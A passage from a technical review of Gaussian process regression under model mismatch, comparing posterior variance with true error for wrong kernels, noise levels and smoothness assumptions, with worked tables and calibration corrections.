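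The resulting predictions are close to the best possible over a wide range of smoothness levels. But no method, Bayesian or otherwise, can produce sets that both cover every target at the stated rate and are as small as each target's smoothness permits. Szabó and colleagues construct targets, which they call "inconvenient truths", for which the tuned ball fails completely.

The coefficients of such a target have long gaps of zeros between stretches of the usual size. A given amount of data reveals the coefficients only up to a certain frequency. When that frequency falls at the end of a gap, the target looks smoother than it is. The marginal likelihood then selects a prior that is too smooth, and the posterior variance is of a smaller order than the squared bias. At these sample sizes, the coverage of the credible ball tends to zero, even if one enlarges the ball by a slowly growing factor.

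A small example shows why the problem does not show up in the data. Suppose a smooth target also has 200 high-frequency coefficients, and the square of each is a tenth of the noise variance of its estimate. In units of that noise variance, they add 20 to the sum of the 200 squared estimates, but the sum also has a standard deviation of 20, so the analyst cannot reliably detect them. A spline with 12 effective parameters removes them almost entirely, which raises its total squared error from about 10 to 30, while its total posterior variance remains 12. The squared error is then 2.5 times the posterior variance.

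Even the best λ would leave these coefficients out, because including them would add more noise than signal. Nychka's result describes a fixed smooth target as the data grow, so it does not rule this out. With ten times as many observations, the sum would shift by ten standard deviations, and the analyst would detect the extra coefficients. An inconvenient truth has further gaps at ever higher frequencies, so the problem returns at larger sample sizes.

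Szabó and colleagues exclude such targets by requiring a "polished tail". For every N beyond some starting point, the sum of all squared coefficients from the N-th onwards must be at most a fixed multiple of the sum over a block that starts at N, for instance from N to 2N. The visible coefficients then limit how large the invisible ones can be. Multiplying the tuned ball's radius by a large enough constant makes its coverage tend to 1 for every target that meets this condition with given constants. The ball's size is also nearly the best possible.

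They argue that the condition excludes few targets. Almost every draw from any of their priors satisfies it, and imposing it hardly makes the estimation problem easier. The first argument will not persuade someone who doubts that the target resembles a draw from any of these priors, and no one can check the condition from the data, because it concerns coefficients too small to detect.

Another option is to relax the definition of coverage. Fully adaptive bands, which would contain the entire curve and adjust their width to its smoothness, do not exist for the usual classes of functions. *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2015) therefore examines the tuned band under a definition that lets the curve leave the band over a small part of its range. Wahba's intervals can similarly miss the curve at about one point in twenty.

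## Gaussian processes that expect a simpler or rougher target

The results for smoothing splines concern one Gaussian process, with inputs spread evenly over an interval. Sollich derives an approximate formula that covers any kernel, noisy outputs and inputs drawn at random. The formula gives the average posterior variance and the average squared error in the same terms, so we can calculate their ratio.

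### Assumed and actual strengths

By Mercer's theorem, a kernel is a sum of components,

k(x, x′) = Σ aᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′).

The φᵢ are fixed functions that are orthonormal over the distribution of the inputs, as the polynomials were on their 25 inputs. A draw from the prior is a weighted sum of the φᵢ, with independent Gaussian weights of variance aᵢ, so aᵢ is the strength the model assumes for component i. The components are sine and cosine waves when the inputs are spread uniformly over an interval whose ends are joined and the kernel depends only on the distance between inputs. A smooth kernel gives very little strength to high frequencies.

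The target f* also has a strength bᵢ for each φᵢ. If f* is a fixed function, bᵢ is the square of its coefficient on φᵢ. If f* is a random draw from another Gaussian process, bᵢ is the average of that square. The strengths add up to the mean square of the function. A target is simpler than the model assumes if many of its bᵢ are zero where aᵢ is not, and rougher if its bᵢ exceed the aᵢ at high frequencies.

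Sollich assumes that the model's kernel and the target's kernel have the same components and differ only in the strengths of those components. Both families of examples below satisfy this assumption.

### The formula

As before, σ² is the assumed noise variance and s² the true one. The posterior variance averaged over inputs and datasets, e, is the model's prediction of its own error. For given training inputs, the posterior variance averaged over test inputs is the trace of the posterior covariance matrix of the weights. Averaging that trace over random training inputs is the hard part of calculating e.

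Sollich does this by adding one observation at a time. Each new observation reduces the covariance matrix by an amount with a denominator of σ² plus the current posterior variance at the new input. The derivation averages the numerator and denominator separately, which replaces the denominator by σ² + e, and treats n as a continuous quantity. The resulting differential equation has the solution

κ = (σ² + e)/n, Lᵢ = aᵢ/(aᵢ + κ), e = κ Σ Lᵢ.

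Because e appears on both sides, we have to solve for it numerically. Lᵢ is the average share of component i that the prediction recovers, and κLᵢ is the average posterior variance of that component's weight.

For the polynomials at evenly spaced inputs, κ was σ²/n. At random inputs the components overlap slightly, so what is still unknown about the rest of the function acts as extra noise in the estimate of each component. κ therefore includes e as well as σ².

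The true error, e*, follows from the same reasoning. The squared bias of component i is bᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)². Its sampling variance is Lᵢ²(s² + e*)/n, a result that Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) give in *The Eigenlearning Framework*. Write g for Σ Lᵢ²/n and add up the components:

e* = g(s² + e*) + Σ bᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)².

Solving for e* gives

e* = [g s² + Σ bᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)²] / (1 − g).

The predicted error satisfies the same equation with σ² in place of s² and aᵢ in place of bᵢ. The factor 1 − g therefore cancels from the error-to-variance ratio:

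e*/e = [g s² + Σ bᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)²] / [g σ² + Σ aᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)²].

The target's strengths and the true noise appear only in the numerator. The ratio is 1 when they equal the assumed values, but it can also be 1 when too much strength in some components offsets too little in others, as with the tuned polynomial of degree 9.

### How good the approximation is

In a separate calculation, Sollich used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random datasets, to show that the formula becomes exact as the number of input dimensions grows. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, used the same method to derive an equivalent formula for any fixed target, including one with components to which the kernel gives no strength. Simon and colleagues derived it again with elementary algebra and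 credit Sollich with the original. Both papers study kernel ridge regression, which makes the same predictions as a Gaussian process, with a penalty called the ridge in place of σ². Their test errors are Sollich's e*, except that Simon and colleagues also include the noise.

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten digits, using a kernel that describes the training of very wide neural networks. It predicted the error closely, even with only a few training images. Telling zeros from ones took fewer examples than telling eights from nines. The kernel's strengths aᵢ were very similar on the two sets of images, but the bᵢ differed, with more of the zeros-and-ones target falling on the strongest components. A Gaussian process with this kernel would therefore have much the same average variance on both tasks but make larger errors on eights and nines.

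The later derivations replace the components with independent Gaussian variables of the same variances. Simon and colleagues note that this is usually accurate in practice, but that it can be inaccurate in specially constructed cases, and that other researchers have shown it to be slightly wrong in some noisy problems with few input dimensions. *Learning Curves for Gaussian Process Regression* (Sollich and Halees, 2002) shows with a solvable example that any approximation using only the strengths the kernel gives the components has limited accuracy, because the components' shapes also matter.

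### Fifty components and fifty observations

Suppose a model has ten strong components with a = 1 and forty weak ones with a = 0.1, and correctly assumes a noise variance of 2.09. With 50 observations, κ is 0.1. The prediction recovers 91% of each strong component and 50% of each weak one. The value of g is 0.365, and the predicted error is 2.91.

In the table, the target's ten strong components always have strength 1, as assumed, and only the strength of the forty weak ones changes. The last three columns are for a smaller model with only the ten strong components.

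| Strength of each weak component in the target | Predicted error, 50 components | True error | Ratio | Predicted error, 10 components | True error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.91 | 1.33 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 1 | 0.49 | 5.37 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 2.91 | 6.06 | 2.1 | 0.49 | 15.1 | 31 |

The predicted error is the same in every row because the variance does not depend on the outputs. The larger model is underconfident by about a factor of two when the target is simpler than it assumes, and overconfident by about a factor of two when the weak components are three times as strong as it assumes. The small model is the better choice if the weak components are absent, but its variance is too small by a factor of 11 when they have a strength of only 0.1.

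Simon and colleagues prove that, for any kernel, the Lᵢ add up to at most n, and to exactly n when the ridge is zero. With 50 observations, the total therefore cannot exceed 50. In the larger model, the strong components account for 9.1 of this and the weak ones for 20, while the remaining 20.9 goes unused because of the assumed noise. If the weak components are absent from the target, the 20 assigned to them recovers nothing and lets in noise.

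Errors also spread from one component to another. Dividing the true error of one component by its predicted error gives

Lᵢ(s² + e*)/(σ² + e) + (1 − Lᵢ)bᵢ/aᵢ.

The fraction multiplying Lᵢ was 1 for the polynomials at evenly spaced inputs with the correct noise variance, but at random inputs it depends on the whole function. When the weak components have strength 0.3, the ratio is 2.3 for them and 1.6 for the ten strong components, even though the prior describes the strong ones perfectly. The variance is therefore too small even for someone who cares only about the strong part of the function, such as a broad trend.

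### Omitted components act as noise

A component with aᵢ = 0 lies outside the model class, so the model cannot learn any of it from the data. By the formula, each unit of target strength there adds 1/(1 − g) to the true error, which is 1.58 in the fifty-component example, and nothing to the predicted error. Of that 1.58, 1 is the missing component itself and 0.58 is added error in the rest of the prediction, because the omitted component makes the outputs at random inputs vary in a way that the model cannot fit. Noise of variance 1 that the model does not allow for would add the same 0.58. Simon and colleagues state the general result that noise has the same effect on the test error as target strength in components that the kernel cannot learn.

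More data remove the indirect damage but not the direct error. With 500 observations instead of 50, the predicted error falls to 0.22, while a unit of strength outside the class adds 1.10 to the true error. For a target that has one such unit but otherwise matches the model, the ratio of true to predicted error rises from 1.5 to 5.9. If the target instead lies inside the class, with weak components three times as strong as assumed, the ratio starts higher, at 2.1, but falls to 1.08.

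The training residuals do register the mismatch. In the notation used here, a formula reported by Simon and colleagues becomes

mean squared residual = [σ²/(σ² + e)]² (s² + e*).

The factor in brackets depends only on the model. In the example, its square is 0.175. The mean squared residuals for the three targets in the table average 0.60, 0.87 and 1.43, and dividing them by 0.175 recovers the errors on new observations, which are 3.4, 5.0 and 8.2. This calculation is a form of generalized cross-validation, because 1 minus the effective number of parameters per observation equals σ²/(σ² + e).

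An analyst who knows the noise variance can subtract it from the total to get the true error, however wrong the prior is. If the noise variance is unknown, the total is ambiguous. A mean squared residual of 1.43 could come from a target with weak components of strength 0.3 and an error of 6.06, or from a perfectly matched target with a noise variance of 4.09 and an error of 4.06.

### Learning in stages

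In Sollich's first simulations, each input is a list of p numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The components are the products of the entries in every subset: a constant, the individual entries, products of pairs, products of triples and so on. A kernel that depends on distance gives the same strength to all products with the same number of entries.

When p is large, the model learns these groups one at a time. The number of observations it needs is proportional to p for the individual entries, p² for the pairs and p³ for the triples. Between these stages, the error plateaus at the total strength of the target's unlearned products. This level does not depend on the model's kernel, provided the kernel gives some strength to each group. The posterior variance also plateaus, but at the total strength the model *assumes* for those products.

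In the simulations, the target came from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel and a length-scale of √p. The model used the same kernel with twice the length-scale, so it assumed a simpler function with weaker interactions between entries. The plateaus for large p are as follows.

| Learned so far | True error | Posterior variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.63 | 0.22 | 2.9 |
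| Individual entries | 0.26 | 0.026 | 10 |
| Pairs | 0.080 | 0.0022 | 37 |

The predictions improve at each stage, but the ratio gets worse because the two kernels differ most in the strengths of the largest products. Doubling the length-scale makes the model overconfident by a factor of 37 once it has learned the pairs.

Between plateaus the error can also rise. Sollich set p = 10 and the true noise variance to 1, then varied the assumed noise variance from 1 down to 0.0001. The curve of error against sample size showed up to three peaks. During each stage, the unlearned products act as extra noise in the outputs. The model's allowance for the total noise is σ² plus the strength it assumes for those products. The error peaks when this allowance is far too small relative to the strength the model assumes for the products it is currently learning. Sollich points out that this can happen even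 when the assumed noise variance is correct, if the kernel gives too little strength to the larger products. Adding data never raises the posterior variance, so the reported uncertainty shrinks while the error climbs to a peak.

Canatar and colleagues produced a peak in the error with real images by adding noise of variance 0.5 to the labels and setting the ridge to 0.01. When they separated the error into squared bias and sampling variance, the peak came entirely from the sampling variance.

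Simon and colleagues found that the error can also rise from the very first observation. If the target consists of a single component, this happens when that component's assumed strength is below

Σ aⱼ² / [2(Σ aⱼ + σ²)],

even if the outputs are exact. In the fifty-component example the threshold is 0.32, so it applies to every weak component. The model mistakes the little it has seen of the weak component for some of the strong ones, and its first few predictions are worse than predicting zero everywhere.

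### Smoothness in one dimension

Sollich's other simulations use a single input between 0 and 1, with the ends joined, and three kernels of different smoothness. Draws from the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel are continuous but have no derivative anywhere. Draws from the modified Bessel kernel have one derivative, and draws from the squared exponential kernel have infinitely many. At high frequency q, the strengths fall as q⁻² for the first kernel, q⁻⁴ for the second, and faster than any power for the third.

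Let the model's strengths fall as q^(−r) and the target's as q^(−r*). With a fixed kernel, the correct noise variance and enough data, the posterior variance falls as n^(−(r−1)/r). How the true error changes depends on whether the model or the target is rougher.

If the model assumes a rougher function than the target (r < r*), the true error and the variance fall at the same rate, which depends only on the model. The bias becomes negligible, and the ratio of error to variance approaches 1 − 1/r. This limit is one half for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel and three quarters for r = 4, the value found for undersmoothed cubic splines.

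If the model assumes a smoother function (r > r*), the true error falls only as n^(−(r*−1)/r), and the ratio grows as n^((r−r*)/r). With r = 4 and r* = 2, the ratio grows as √n, as it does for the spline fitted to a step. For a squared exponential kernel, r is effectively infinite and the error falls only as a power of the logarithm of n, so the ratio is nearly proportional to n. This is almost as bad as for a straight line fitted to a curve, even though the kernel gives some strength to every frequency.

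The table applies Sollich's formula to the settings of these simulations. The target comes from the modified Bessel kernel and has a variance of about 1. All length-scales are 0.1, and the true and assumed noise variances are both 0.1.

| Observations | Posterior variance, squared exponential | True error | Ratio | Posterior variance, Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | True error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
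| 100 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 1.8 | 0.099 | 0.034 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0069 | 5.4 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.0041 | 29 | 0.0073 | 0.0035 | 0.48 |

The kernel that is too smooth predicts better at first. By 10,000 observations, the kernel that is too rough predicts better, although its posterior variance is about fifty times larger. An analyst who chose the kernel with the smaller reported variance would then pick the less accurate one. The correct kernel would have errors of 0.017, 0.0028 and 0.0005, so both mistakes reduce accuracy substantially.

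The simulations agree with the predicted rates but cover too small a range of sample sizes to determine the exponents precisely. For noise-free data on a regular grid, *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (Spigler, Geiger and Wyart, 2019) proves decay rates that also follow from Sollich's approximations.

Sollich explains why data never outweigh the whole prior of a Gaussian process, although enough data do outweigh the prior of a model with a fixed number of weights. The strengths aᵢ have a finite sum, the prior variance, so infinitely many of them are close to zero. However large n is, many are still far below σ²/n.

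### Assuming too little noise

A model that assumes too small a noise variance treats noise as part of the function. In this case, Sollich's one-dimensional simulations show another plateau, which becomes more pronounced as σ² decreases. If the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model in the table assumed a noise variance of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the formula predicts that its posterior variance would fall from 0.051 to 0.0059 between 100 and 1,000 observations, while its true error would fall only from 0.096 to 0.075.

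When the assumed noise is zero and the inputs are closely spaced, this model draws an almost straight line from each observation to the next. Every prediction is then a weighted average of two noisy outputs, no matter how many others there are, so its error levels off at two thirds of the noise variance, or 0.067. The formula correctly gives a plateau but puts it at 0.1 in this limit, which shows how far off the approximation can be with a single input dimension.

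For any positive σ², the plateau eventually ends because the model starts to average over more neighbours, but the ratio does not return to 1. For a target smoother than the model assumes, the ratio approaches (1 − 1/r)s²/σ², which is 50 in this example.

### How far tuning repairs the mismatch

All of these results hold the hyperparameters fixed. In *Can Gaussian Process Regression Be Made Robust Against Model Mismatch?*, Sollich (2004) asks whether choosing them by maximizing the evidence removes the problems. He approximates the average evidence, finds the hyperparameters that maximize it and calculates the error there. When the inputs have many dimensions, this error is the lowest that any method could achieve. In their review *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) add that when the inputs are lists of +1 and −1, the multiple peaks disappear and the error falls steadily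 with more data.

However, the tuned hyperparameters need not be the true ones, and Sollich gives the noise level as an example. The learning stages suggest that this happens because the products of pairs and triples look just like independent noise while the model is learning the individual entries. The data then determine only the sum of the noise variance and the strength of those products, so the evidence cannot be used to separate the two.

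Suppose that, in the earlier example with a true noise variance of 1, the model's length-scale stays at twice the true one while the analyst tunes the prior scale and the noise. Scaling the prior up by 1.9 and setting the noise variance to 1.21 gives the best possible predictions at this stage. The predictive variance for new observations is also correct, at 1.26 by the end of the stage. But the posterior variance is 0.050, while the squared error against the target is 0.264, about five times as large. The noise estimate includes error from the misfit, as it did for the straight line.

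Sollich also found that the best hyperparameters can be out of reach for the chosen kernel, and that maximizing the evidence can then make the predictions worse. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel shows how they can be out of reach. When the inputs are long lists of +1 and −1, this kernel gives products of two or more entries at least as much total strength as the individual entries, whatever its length-scale. If the target is linear in the entries and the noise is low, no choice of length-scale, prior scale and noise variance gives the right balance.

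With a single input, tuning seems to work better. According to a slide presentation of both papers on the site Sambuz, *Mismatched Models & Can GP Regression Be Made Robust Against*, the peaks and plateaus disappear and the error falls at the best possible rate, even with the wrong kernel. The predictive variance can still differ from the true squared error by a constant factor, as it does for the tuned spline fitted to a step.

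These averages also assume that the test inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs. In *Implications of Gaussian process kernel mismatch for out-of-distribution data*, Coker and Doshi-Velez find that tuned hyperparameters typically give the best possible predictions when this holds, but can give poor predictions on inputs from a different distribution. They tried three remedies: estimating the smoothness from the data, replacing the Gaussian process with a Student-t process, which has heavier tails, and learning a more flexible kernel with a neural network. They found some evidence that the first two help.

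## Interpolating exact data with the wrong smoothness

Engineers often replace an expensive computer simulation, such as a model of turbulent flow in an injector, with a Gaussian process fitted to a limited number of runs. Repeating a run gives the same output, so the data contain no noise. With σ² = 0, the formulas for the prediction and its variance become

m(x) = cᵀK⁻¹y and v(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀK⁻¹c.

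The prediction passes through every observation, and the variance there is zero. Between observations, the variance depends on how smooth the kernel assumes the function to be. Without noise, the variance falls faster as observations are added, so a wrong smoothness assumption can put it much further from the true squared error than in the noisy examples of the previous section.

### Matérn kernels

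The Matérn kernels are a family with an explicit smoothness setting, ν. For two inputs a distance r apart,

k(r) = [2^(1−ν)/Γ(ν)] (√(2ν) r/ℓ)^ν K_ν(√(2ν) r/ℓ),

where ℓ is the length-scale, Γ is the gamma function and K_ν is a modified Bessel function. With ν = 1/2 this reduces to e^(−r/ℓ), the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel of the previous section. With ν = 3/2 it is (1 + √3 r/ℓ)e^(−√3 r/ℓ), whose draws have one derivative, and with ν = 5/2 they have two. As ν grows, the kernel approaches the squared exponential. The data often say little about ν, as Rivera notes, so many users fix it at one of these standard values.

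### The variance as a worst case

Without noise, the posterior variance has a second meaning that involves no random functions. Write the target as a weighted sum of the kernel's components, f* = Σ wᵢφᵢ, and define its size by

‖f*‖² = Σ wᵢ²/aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the strength that the kernel assumes for component i. A function is large in this sense if it has much weight on components that the kernel expects to be weak. The functions of finite size form the kernel's space, which mathematicians call its reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

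Let eᵢ be the prediction error at x when the target is φᵢ alone. The prediction is linear in the data, so the error for f* is Σ wᵢeᵢ. Averaging its square over draws from the prior gives Σ aᵢeᵢ², which is therefore v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ wᵢeᵢ)² ≤ (Σ wᵢ²/aᵢ)(Σ aᵢeᵢ²) = ‖f*‖² v(x),

with equality when each wᵢ is proportional to aᵢeᵢ. So the posterior standard deviation √v is also the largest possible error at x for a function of size 1. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, derive a general version, which covers integrals and derivatives as well as function values.

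Brownian motion, for example, has the kernel min(x, x′), and the size of a function f that starts at zero is given by ‖f‖² = ∫ f′(x)² dx. With observations at 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, the posterior mean joins neighbouring observations with straight lines, and the variance halfway between two of them is 1/(4n). The function of size 1 with the largest error at that midpoint is zero except for a tent over the gap. The error is the tent's height, 1/(2√n), which equals the posterior standard deviation.

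If the kernel has infinitely many components, the guarantee does not apply to draws from the prior, because each term wᵢ²/aᵢ averages 1 and the draw therefore has infinite size. The variance still equals the squared error on average over draws. Neither result holds for a fixed function of infinite size. Suppose the target jumps from 0 to 1 in the middle of a gap between data points. The Brownian model predicts 1/2 there, so the squared error is 1/4 however many points there are, while the variance is 1/(4n).

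### One pair of kernels, both ways round

Brownian motion behaves locally like a Matérn draw with ν = 1/2. The integral of a Brownian motion, which is the random part of the cubic spline's prior, behaves locally like one with ν = 3/2. The table gives results for a target drawn from one of these processes and a model that assumes the other. The Brownian motion, whether integrated or not, has variance 1 per unit length. The values are averages over the interval for large n.

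| Model | Target | Squared error | Lowest possible squared error | Posterior variance | Error-to-variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Brownian (too smooth) | Brownian | 0.179/n | 0.167/n | 0.0057/n³ | 32n² |
| Brownian (too rough) | Integrated Brownian | 0.0111/n³ | 0.0057/n³ | 0.167/n | 0.067/n² |

The wrong kernel affects the predictions much less than the predictive variance. The squared error is 8% above the minimum when the kernel is too smooth, and about double the minimum when it is too rough. With a hundred points, the variance is about 320,000 times too small when the kernel is too smooth, so a typical error is more than 500 predicted standard deviations. When the kernel is too rough, the variance is about 150,000 times too large. With noisy data and the same two smoothness settings, the ratio of squared error to predictive variance grew only as √n when the kernel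 was too smooth and settled at one half when it was too rough.

Karvonen (2021), in *Estimation of the Scale Parameter for a Misspecified Gaussian Process Model*, gives the rates for Matérn kernels and inputs of any dimension d. If the points fill the domain evenly and the model's smoothness ν is at least the target's smoothness ν₀, the posterior variance falls as n^(−2ν/d) and the squared error as n^(−2ν₀/d). The ratio of squared error to variance therefore grows as n^(2(ν−ν₀)/d). In one dimension with ν = 3/2 and ν₀ = 1/2, this gives the n² in the table. In ten dimensions with the same ν and ν₀, it gives n^0.2, so a hundredfold increase in data raises the ratio by a factor of only 2.5.

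### Estimating the scale

Since multiplying the kernel by a factor q changes only the variances, a modeller can use q to correct them without touching the predictions. The value that maximises the marginal likelihood is

q̂ = yᵀK⁻¹y/n.

One can also write it as

q̂ = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ₋₁(xᵢ))²/vᵢ₋₁(xᵢ),

where mᵢ₋₁ and vᵢ₋₁ are the prediction and variance based on the first i − 1 observations. In other words, q̂ is the average error-to-variance ratio as the dataset grows one point at a time.

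Karvonen uses this form to prove that the average of q̂ grows as n^(2(ν−ν₀)/d) when the kernel is too smooth. The i-th term of the sum grows as i^(2(ν−ν₀)/d), so the average grows as the same power of n. This cancels the growth in the ratio, so the scaled variance falls at the correct rate even though ν is wrong. The theorem does not give the remaining constant.

Another estimate of q, from leave-one-out cross-validation, is the average ratio of squared error to variance at the left-out observations. The next table compares the two estimates on the Brownian pair, using the ratio of average squared error to average scaled variance.

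| Model | Scale fixed at 1 | Maximum likelihood | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too smooth | 32n² | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| Too rough | 0.067/n² | 0.13/n | 0.05 |

The maximum likelihood and leave-one-out estimates differ because maximum likelihood also counts predictions from small datasets. When the kernel is too smooth, the mismatch is milder at small sample sizes, so these early terms lower q̂ and leave the model more overconfident. When the kernel is too rough, the early terms have the largest ratios and dominate the average. The estimate then falls only as 1/n, but the variance needs a correction that falls as 1/n². Leave-one-out uses only datasets of n − 1 points and gets the rate right in both cases.

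The leave-one-out estimate still has the wrong constant. With the too-rough kernel, three quarters of the estimate comes from the last point, which has a neighbour on only one side. Dropping that point raises the ratio of squared error to variance from 0.05 to 0.2. The variance remains too large because leaving out a point doubles the gap the model has to interpolate across, and for a smooth target this increases the squared error more than the variance.

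Karvonen's theorem does not cover kernels that are too rough for the target. The proof needs error rates for targets smoother than the kernel implies, and general results exist only for targets about twice as smooth as the functions in the kernel's space.

### Guarantees for a fixed function

A computer simulation is one fixed function, not a random draw. For this case, Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, follow the quantity

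|f*(x) − m(x)| / √(q̂ v(x))

as n grows. They call the model asymptotically overconfident at x if this tends to infinity, and asymptotically underconfident if it tends to zero. In the overconfident case, a credible interval at any fixed level eventually misses the true value for good. In the underconfident case, it eventually always contains it. A model that is neither is "asymptotically honest", which they describe as a weak requirement. A squared error that stayed at seven times the variance would meet it.

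Their main theorem limits how fast overconfidence can grow when maximum likelihood sets the scale. It applies to Matérn and similar kernels, to points that fill the domain evenly, and to targets that vanish near the boundary and have an exact degree of smoothness, no higher than that of the kernel's space. However large the mismatch in smoothness, the quantity above then grows at most as √n, up to a power of log n, so the error-to-variance ratio grows at most roughly as n. With a fixed scale, the corresponding limit for integrals is n^(2(α−β)/d), where α is the smoothness of the kernel's space and β that of the target, which can be a much higher power of n.

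If the target f* lies in the kernel's space, the ratio of squared error to predictive variance grows at most as n. The maximum-likelihood scale q̂ equals ‖m‖²/n, and m has the smallest norm of any function in the space that passes through the data, so q̂ is at most ‖f*‖²/n. Once the data include a nonzero value, ‖m‖ cannot shrink to zero, so q̂ falls at exactly the rate 1/n. The squared error is at most ‖f*‖²v, and dividing it by the predictive variance q̂v gives the bound on the ratio.

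The theorem does not imply that such growth occurs, and for smooth targets the opposite can happen. For f*(x) = x² with the Brownian kernel, ‖f*‖² = 4/3, the scale estimate is close to 4/(3n), and the average squared error is 0.15/n² times the average scaled variance. Karvonen and colleagues prove that this kind of underconfidence is general for targets about twice as smooth as the kernel's space requires, if α exceeds d.

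Assuming the wrong smoothness also affects integrals. With the Brownian kernel, the estimate of ∫ f*(x) dx is the trapezoidal rule, which adds up the areas under the straight lines between observations. For f*(x) = x² and a hundred points, the reported standard deviation is twenty times the actual error. In a safety-critical application, this overestimate is better than overconfidence, but it leads the user to run unnecessary simulations.

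In Karvonen and colleagues' simulations, the scale estimate followed the predicted rates but oscillated strongly, and the oscillations seemed to depend on where the points fell relative to three kinks in the target. The simulations are limited evidence that the true ratio grows more slowly than the theorem allows.

When the kernel is very smooth, the guarantee for functions in its space can fail to cover ordinary targets. For the squared exponential kernel and the target x², Xu and Stein conjectured that q̂ grows as n^(3/2). Since q̂ shrinks for every function in the kernel's space, the conjecture implies that x² lies outside it, even though x² is very smooth.

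Wang (2020) proves in *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function* that, even for targets inside the space, the confidence intervals are not reliable when the data are exact and the scale is estimated by maximum likelihood. If the data are noisy instead, the modeller can set the assumed noise level to get either the best rate of prediction or reliable intervals, but not both.

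### Level and shape

A single factor q can correct the average level of the variance but not how the variance changes across inputs. The target with one jump is an extreme case. For the Brownian kernel, maximum likelihood and leave-one-out both set q to 1, which makes the average squared error half the average variance at every sample size. But all of the error lies in the gap that contains the jump, where the ratio of squared error to variance reaches n.

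The outputs affect the variance only through q, so no choice of q can make the variance larger near a jump than in an equally wide gap elsewhere. A correction that fixes this must vary with x, which requires evidence about the local errors.

Rivera proposes such a correction for noisy data, based on a calibration ratio, which is the true expected squared error at x divided by the fitted model's predictive variance there. The ratio is unknown, but Rivera shows that under smooth, direction-independent kernels it varies smoothly between observations, so one can estimate it at the observed inputs and use the estimates at nearby ones.

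The procedure divides the data at random into five parts, refits the model to four of them and predicts the fifth. It repeats this for twenty random divisions. It then averages the squared errors at each observed input, subtracts the noise variance and divides by the average reported variance. It estimates the noise variance by extrapolating the differences between closely spaced observations to zero distance, because the model's own estimate is too large when the kernel is too smooth.

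Each ratio is very noisy because it uses only one observation. Rivera limits the ratios to between 0.5 and 4 and averages their logarithms over neighbouring inputs, so that ratios of 2 and 1/2 cancel. Rivera then multiplies the model's variance at the new input by the result. A last step widens the interval further if the held-out errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

In the simulations, the model always used a squared exponential kernel on the unit square, while the true process ranged from one that matched the model exactly to a Matérn process with ν = 1/2. The process variance was ten times the noise variance. The table gives results for nominal 95% intervals near the centre of a grid of 100 points, from 1,000 runs each.

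| True process | Coverage, usual variance | Average width | Coverage, corrected | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 94% | 0.98 | 99% | 1.67 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 88% | 1.27 | 96% | 1.88 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 82% | 1.48 | 94% | 2.14 |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 63% | 2.11 | 86% | 3.65 |

For ν = 3/2, the corrected variance near the centre averaged 0.26, compared with a true squared error of 0.28. For ν = 1/2, the correction was too small. The true calibration ratio near the centre was about 4.3, so the intervals needed to be 2.1 times as wide, but the correction widened them only by a factor of 1.7, partly because individual ratios were capped at 4. On an irregular design, coverage rose only from 63% to 81%.

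When the kernel was correct, the correction made the intervals 70% wider for no benefit, and the excess width grew with the sample size. Rivera attributes this excess to cross-validation, which measures the error of models fitted to fewer observations. The correction may still be worthwhile if, as Rivera argues, an exactly correct kernel is rare in practice.

A single factor would not have been enough in the simulations, because with ν = 1/2 the usual intervals covered 63% near the centre but 69% near the edges. The squared exponential kernel already gives a larger variance at the edges, which makes up for part of the mismatch there. Two older bootstrap corrections, which allow for uncertainty in the kernel's settings but not in its form, reached at most 69% coverage near the centre.

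### Beyond a phase transition

Rivera's correction needs observations near the point of interest. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (Wei, Zampetakis and Sous, 2026) tests Gaussian processes where there are no nearby observations. The models are trained on data from one side of a phase transition, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetisation, and predict values on the other side.

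Posterior variance was compared with squared error on two datasets. The first was a formula for the free energy of a ferromagnet as a function of temperature and magnetisation. The critical temperature was 1.5, the training data covered temperatures from 2 to 3, and the test region ran from 1 to 2. The second was a set of photoemission spectra, which record the electrons that light knocks out of a material, measured on a copper-oxide superconductor. The training data covered 95 to 150 kelvin and the test region 65 to 95 kelvin, with the transition near 90. The models assumed almost no noise. The kernel came from a search over combinations of standard kernels that used only the training region.

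The Gaussian process predicted well, locating the magnet's critical temperature to within 1.3%. Inside the training region the variance was accurate, and almost every true value lay within two standard deviations of the prediction. Below the transition, the squared error was about ten times the variance for the magnet and about five times for the superconductor, though the variance still rose and fell with the error.

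A single scale factor would have corrected most of the mismatch here, but estimating it from the training data would not have worked. The variance matched the error inside the training region, so the estimate would have been close to 1. Measuring a few points beyond the transition did not help much either. For the magnet, an error estimate from twenty random test points was less than half the true value more often than not, and the bias disappeared only with several hundred points.

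Wei and colleagues propose a worst-case bound instead. Among all functions in a chosen class, they find the one with the largest ratio of mean square in the test region to mean square in the training region. They multiply that ratio by the error on held-out training data to get an upper bound on the test error. The bound requires no measurements from beyond the transition, and it exceeded the measured error on all five of their datasets.

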